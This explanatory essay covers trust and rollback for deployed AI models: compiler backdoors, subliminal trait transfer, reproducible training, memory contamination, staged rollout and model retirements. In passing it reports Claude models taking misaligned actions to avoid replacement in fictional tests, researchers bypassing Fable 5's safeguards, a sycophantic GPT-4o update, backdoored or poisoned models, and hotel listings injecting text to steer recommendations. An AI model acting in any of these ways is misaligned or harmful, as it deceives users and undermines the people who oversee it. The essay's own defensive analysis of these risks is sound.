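All these records depend on tools that someone may have tampered with. In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described a malicious compiler that inserted a backdoor whenever it compiled the program that checks passwords. When it compiled a new version of itself, it inserted the code that did this, along with the code for copying itself, into the new compiler. Thompson could then delete the malicious lines from the source code. Anyone who read the source of either program would find nothing wrong, but each new compiler would still pass the backdoor on to the next.

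David A. Wheeler developed a reply in the 2000s, which he called diverse double-compiling. Suppose the makers of a compiler produced the program *A* by compiling its source code *s* with the compiler itself. An investigator takes an independent compiler *T*, written by other people, and does the following:

1. She compiles *s* with *T* and gets a program *B*₁. It contains different instructions from *A*, because *T* translates differently, but it should do the same job.
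2. She compiles *s* with *B*₁ and gets *B*₂.
3. She compares *B*₂ with *A*.

If *A* is honest and always gives the same output for the same input, *B*₂ and *A* are bit-for-bit identical. If *A* contains Thompson's backdoor, *B*₂ lacks it and the two differ. *T* can have other faults, as long as it doesn't contain the same backdoor.

An AI model can be in the position of Thompson's compiler when it writes training examples for its successor or reviews the successor's training code. If the successor has picked up a hidden trait through subliminal learning, retraining it on the same data reproduces the trait.

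To follow Wheeler, the developer would also need an unrelated model to write the examples in place of the old one. This would probably remove traits that pass only between models with the same starting weights. But she could no longer check for an exact match, as she could with two compilers that correctly follow the same source code and so must produce the same program. Even two harmless models will write different examples, and the successors trained on them will have different weights. She can only compare how the successors behave, with the usual limits of behavioural tests. An independent model is also hard to find, because developers train on much of the same public text and sometimes on the output of one another's models.

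### How far repeatable training has come

Repeatable training would still let people check the narrower claim that the recorded data and code produced the released weights. Rounding was the main obstacle, and engineers have recently made a lot of progress on it.

*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines Lab found in 2025 that much of the variation in a model's answers at a temperature of zero comes from batching. A server processes several users' requests together, and the number of requests affects the order in which it adds numbers. The company's new code gave identical output in 1,000 runs of the model Qwen3-8B, but reduced throughput by about 61.5 per cent. Another team reduced this overhead to about 34 per cent and helped extend the approach to reinforcement learning. *Different Parallelism, Same Bits* (2026), also on repeatable reinforcement learning,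 cites an October 2026 NVIDIA post on exactly repeatable pre-training at scale.

The most complete public example is Open-1B, a small language model released in September 2026. According to *OPEN-1B* (2026), every operation in its training gives the same bits on ordinary processors, NVIDIA GPUs and Apple GPUs. Its developers published the whole pre-training dataset, the code and a copy of the model saved every 100 steps. Anyone can pick a step and rerun it on a home computer, so many people could share the work of checking the run. Exact reproducibility made the central calculations several times slower than in standard software.

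Fine-tuning takes less computation to repeat. *ReplayAudit* (2026) describes an audit in which the provider keeps sealed records of an outsourced fine-tuning job and an auditor replays selected parts. In tests on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, all 2,100 replayed steps matched exactly, and training steps in those runs took only 9 to 11 per cent longer than usual. The travel site could reasonably ask its contractor for a similar audit. Asking the same of a frontier developer would be much harder, because an auditor would need access to secret training data and a large number of the developer's chips.

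*ReplayAudit* also tests a case that the audit is not designed to catch, in which the provider committed to poisoned data in its records. Replaying the training on that data would produce the same poisoned model, so the hashes would match.

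## Rolling back a harmful update

Tests and signed records will not prevent the release of every harmful version, so an operator needs a way to restore the previous one. Suppose the travel site installs a new version on Monday, and on Thursday an employee notices that the assistant has been booking non-refundable fares without asking. If she restores Sunday's version, the next session starts with the same weights, prompt, settings and tools as before the update. A stateless agent's behaviour depends only on the version and the input, so F_v(*x*) is again what it was on Sunday for every *x*. She can do this without knowing what went wrong, which is especially useful when the cause is somewhere in billions of weights that nobody can read.

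A rollback doesn't remove the bad version's work from the transcripts of existing sessions. Some of the models that Menon and colleagues tested kept drifting after they took over another model's transcript, so the site should end any sessions in progress and start new ones.

### Memory written under the bad version

Suppose the assistant keeps notes, and on Tuesday the bad version wrote that customers dislike being asked about refunds. After the rollback, the Sunday version would read that note on Friday and might stop asking too. The site could also restore Sunday's notes, but it would lose everything customers had legitimately told the assistant since Sunday. If the bad version had also changed the notes' format, engineers would have to convert them before the old version could use them.

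Searching for harmful notes by their content works poorly. *memorywire* (2026) reports a test in which researchers planted 30 harmful entries in an agent's memory and tried seven ways of cleaning it. The score, from 0 to 1, measured how well each method removed the harmful entries, kept the useful ones and prevented the harm from coming back. Deleting every entry from an untrusted source scored highest, at 0.64, while software that looked for suspicious content scored 0.036. After a bad update, the agent itself is the source of the harmful notes, so to delete them by source, the site would need a record of which version wrote each note.

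By the time a harmful update is rolled back, other notes may repeat its error. In a case described in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026), an agent had stored the wrong name for a button in its raw evidence, an observation drawn from that evidence, and a short summary. Deleting the faulty memories or resetting the memory completely also removed useful context, which led to new wrong answers. The agent gave the right answer only after a repair that replayed the affected steps. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) concludes that a rollback should also cover summaries, learned skills, permissions, cached plans and shared files. Few systems can do this, and *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, calls rollback "the rarest capability".

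### What has to be ready

An operator should store the weights, prompt, settings and tools together as one version. If engineers can restore each of the four separately, they can produce 16 combinations of old and new, only two of which have ever served customers. Nobody has tested an old prompt with new weights, for example.

Parts of an old version can also stop working. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the API version dated 21 October 2026 rejects requests that set a temperature. An operator whose old version relied on that setting would also have to return to an earlier API version. *The Rollback Is the Product* (paddo, 2026) gives the example of old code that reads a database column engineers have since deleted. It recommends adding the new column first and keeping both until nobody needs to go back.

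The old version also needs machines to run on. Suppose the travel assistant uses 1,000 servers and only 50 still have the old version loaded. The site can move about 5 per cent of its traffic immediately. Until engineers reload the remaining servers, it must turn the other customers away or leave them with the bad version. Large suppliers face the same delay, and OpenAI needed about 24 hours to reverse the April 2025 update that made GPT-4o flatter users.

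The operator should also decide in advance what will trigger a rollback, since people who have worked on an update for months can usually find a reason to wait another day. The site might choose to revert if the assistant books without asking in more than 3 of 1,000 sampled sessions. A program can apply such a rule. Stripe released new versions of its payment software 5,978 times in a year and automatically rolled back 1,100 of them, or 18 per cent. As paddo notes, Stripe has not said how many were false alarms. A false alarm does relatively little harm when the agent is stateless, because the old version was working the day before and there is no memory to repair.

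Finally, someone on duty must have permission to roll back an update. One person who tried to stop the axios attack lacked the permissions to do so, and xAI's bot kept posting for hours after staff noticed the problem. It seems reasonable to require two people for a release but only one for a rollback, because the old version has already passed review. But an attacker could use this power to restore a version with a known weakness, so the operator should limit which versions one person can restore alone.

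### How long suppliers keep old models

A customer of a hosted model can return to an old version only while the supplier serves it. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model and three months for specialized variants, but preview models may get as little as two weeks. It can shorten any of these periods over safety or legal concerns. In October 2026, however, OpenAI gave only three months' notice for its remaining dated snapshots of GPT-4o and for GPT-4.1. A customer's fine-tuned model shuts down with the model it is based on, though some customers can pay for dedicated capacity after the shutdown date.

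Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model, and requests to a retired model fail. It announced the retirement of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 September 2026 and retired the model 61 days later. A customer that spent 45 of those days testing a replacement before switching had only 16 days left to switch back. A customer that switched in the last week had almost no chance of discovering a slow-to-appear fault before the old model was retired.

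In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promises to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. It still retires models because the cost and complexity of serving them grow roughly in proportion to their number. Anthropic could therefore bring an old model back, and researchers might study it later, but the promise doesn't give customers a version to return to in an emergency. Safety is one reason for the commitments, because in fictional tests some Claude models that faced replacement and had no other recourse took misaligned actions to avoid it. Anthropic now also interviews models before retirement and records their preferences, without promising to act on them.

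Model names that can be moved to a new version are riskier to depend on. In March 2025 OpenAI offered the current ChatGPT version of GPT-4o through its API as chatgpt-4o-latest and said it planned to bring the improvements to a dated snapshot. Wu (2026) reports in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* that OpenAI removed the name in February 2026 and had not published a snapshot of that version. The newest dated snapshot of GPT-4o is from November 2024.

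An operator that runs an open-weight model on its own machines avoids all of this, because it can keep the file indefinitely. But nobody can withdraw a harmful open model from everyone who has downloaded it. Lawfare makes this point about government policy, but it applies equally to a developer that discovers a backdoor in its own release.

### Exposure and staged rollout

The expected number of harmful runs before a rollback is

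exposure = rate × runs per day × days until reversal × share of traffic.

Suppose an agent runs 10 million times a day, a new version does harm in 0.1 per cent of runs, and the operator reverses the update four days after release. If every run used the new version, there would be 0.001 × 10,000,000 × 4 = 40,000 harmful runs. A staged rollout that sent only 1 per cent of traffic to the new version during those four days would reduce that to 400. CrowdStrike lacked this protection because it sent its faulty file to everyone at once.

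This comparison assumes that both releases take four days to reverse, but part of the delay may consist of waiting for enough failures to form a pattern. Let *r* be the failure rate, *n* the number of runs per day and *s* the share of traffic. If people notice the fault after *k* harmful runs and need another *a* days to investigate and revert, the total delay is *k*/(*rns*) + *a* days, and the exposure is

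*k* + *rnsa*.

A smaller share reduces the harm done during the investigation, but the first *k* harmful runs still happen and take longer to accumulate. The table shows how long an operator would wait, on average, for 20 harmful runs.

| Failure rate | Share of traffic | Harmful runs per day | Time until 20 have happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 100% | 10,000 | 3 minutes |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 100 | 5 hours |
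| 1 in 1,000,000 | 100% | 10 | 2 days |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% | 0.1 | 200 days |

For the common fault, a five-hour wait is worthwhile because it cuts the later harm by 99 per cent. For the rare fault, a four-day trial on 1 per cent of traffic has a 67 per cent chance of containing no harmful runs. The operator would then release the version to everyone with more confidence than the trial justifies. Tests aimed at the most dangerous situations are better at finding such faults.

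Staging also achieves little if the stages are shorter than the time it takes to notice a problem. According to paddo, the hosting company Vercel moves through 5, 10, 25 and 50 per cent of users at six hours a stage. At that pace, the version with the 0.1 per cent failure rate would cause 2,250 harmful runs on the first day instead of 10,000. But if the operator took four days to reverse it, the total would be 32,250, only about a fifth less than with an immediate full release. Amazon takes most of a week to reach all its machines. After the faults in Claude Code, Anthropic promised gradual rollouts and "soak periods", in which a version stays at one stage for a while before it spreads further. These periods would have to be fairly long, because engineers had needed more than a week to find one of those faults.

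A slow rollout delays good updates as well. If a new version fixes a weakness that attackers are already exploiting, keeping it at 1 per cent of traffic for four days leaves the other 99 per cent unprotected. The operator has to weigh that known danger against the chance that the new version introduces a fault.

Staged rollouts are easier to interpret when agents are stateless. The operator can assign each session to the old or new version at random and compare the results under the same conditions. With shared memory, the old version could read notes the new one wrote, and both groups might get worse together.

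### What a rollback cannot undo

The restored assistant will ask before it books, but customers still hold the non-refundable tickets that the bad version bought. *Revisable by Design* (2026) separates an agent's context, which a program can always cut back to an earlier point, from its changes to the outside world, which it can only partly reverse. The remedy for past actions is compensation, such as cancelling a booking or repaying the customer. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) proposes a program that logs each action and, when a task fails, runs the matching corrections in reverse order. If the assistant booked a flight and then used the booking number to order a transfer, the program would cancel the transfer first, while the booking number was still valid.

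Some actions, such as sending an email, cannot be reversed. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) proposes labelling in advance whether each tool call is reversible. An operator could use these labels to require a person's approval for irreversible actions, at least during the first weeks of a new version. The log should also record which version took each action. Otherwise, the site's operator would know that 400 bookings were probably wrong but not which ones. The operator should also reverse changes to files, such as a rewritten test, because the restored version will read those files.

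The bad version's outputs may also have become training data. If a supplier releases a new version every five hours, as Cursor can, it could train about 19 versions in the four days before anyone notices a fault. Restoring the deployed model doesn't repair versions trained on those outputs. The remedy is to retrain from a copy of the weights saved before the contamination, without anything the bad version wrote. Because of subliminal learning, reviewers should exclude this material by its origin, not its appearance, which requires a record of which model wrote each example. Other companies may have trained on the outputs too, and the supplier can warn them but can't retrain their models.

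A backdoor may predate the last version believed to be good. Several releases of SolarWinds' Orion contained the same backdoor, so a customer who rolled back one release could have restored another infected version. Once investigators know the trigger, they can test stored versions for the backdoor. If it persisted in every version after it first appeared, a binary search can find the first infected version among 64 in at most six tests. The operator can then restore the version before it, if someone kept a copy. If the backdoor came from pre-training, every version may contain it, and the remaining choices are another supplier's model or a newly trained one. In the meantime, a filter could block inputs that contain the trigger.

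A rollback can also remove a security fix that arrived with the harmful update. Suppose hotel owners had been adding a paragraph to their listings to manipulate the assistant's recommendations, and the updated assistant ignores it. Restoring the old version would make the attack work again. If the fix is in the scaffold, engineers can add it to the old version and test the combination. If the fix and the fault came from the same training run, engineers can't separate them, so they have to block the attack outside the model or suspend hotel recommendations until a repaired version is ready. Releasing security fixes separately avoids much of this problem.

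### GPT-4o's return in August 2025

People can come to depend on a model version, which makes it harder to replace. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. Many protested, and on 12 August OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that GPT-4o was back, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI restores GPT-4o access in ChatGPT after user complaints* (2025). VentureBeat reports that all paying users got access and that Altman promised plenty of notice before any future removal. Restoring the model quickly was probably easier because OpenAI had never stopped serving it through its API, as Willison noted at the time.

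*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 posts from only 381 accounts in the first days of the protest. About 13 per cent described the model as part of the writer's work or routine, and 27 per cent expressed an emotional attachment to it. In a larger collection of posts up to March 2026, Wu found that 28 per cent of those giving a reason cited the lack of an equivalent replacement. Both researchers collected posts with the hashtag #keep4o, so their figures describe the protesters, not ChatGPT's users in general.

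The protest is weak evidence of whether GPT-4o was good for people. Users praised its warmth, and OpenAI had already had to withdraw one version for flattering them. Some users may value the same harmful disposition that a supplier wants to remove. The supplier will probably meet less resistance if it acts early. GPT-4o had been the default for 451 days, compared with four days in the example above.

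Restoring GPT-4o as an option also did not fully restore the old service. In September 2025 OpenAI's head of ChatGPT confirmed that the system could switch to another model in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, even if the user had chosen GPT-4o. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. About two weeks earlier, OpenAI (2026) explained that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day and that newer models offered more control over tone.

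### The forced withdrawal of June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026, along with Claude Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected partners. Three days later, a US government order barred foreign nationals from using either model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the order required a licence for any export or transfer and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

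The government was worried about misuse, not value drift. Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that other public models could find the same flaws, and that recalling models for such narrow faults would stop nearly all new releases. The Commerce Department had not held a formal review with other agencies, and according to S&P Global (2026), a department official told Congress that no such review was required. An operator therefore has to plan for a withdrawal that neither it nor its supplier has chosen.

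The government let selected US organizations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day in a slightly different version. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new safety classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and sends blocked ones to the older Claude Opus 4.8. The classifier stopped the Amazon technique in over 99 per cent of cases, but it also flagged more harmless coding requests. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* reports that some users soon complained of worse performance and of blocked questions about basic biology. Customers that had tested Fable 5 in June needed to test it again because of these changes.

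In *Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Suspensions Are a Sovereignty Warning Bell*, Gartner judged the immediate damage limited because Fable 5 had been public for only three days. Few companies could have come to depend on it, and their previous models were still running. Gartner advised customers to choose a replacement for each task themselves instead of accepting the supplier's default, and to pause any task that could not tolerate changed safety behaviour.

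Temporary replacements can easily become permanent. Cosmic, whose software runs scheduled AI agents for websites, automatically moved affected agents to Opus 4.8. The withdrawal lasted less than three weeks, but Cosmic's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back* told customers that these agents would stay on Opus 4.8 unless somebody switched them back.
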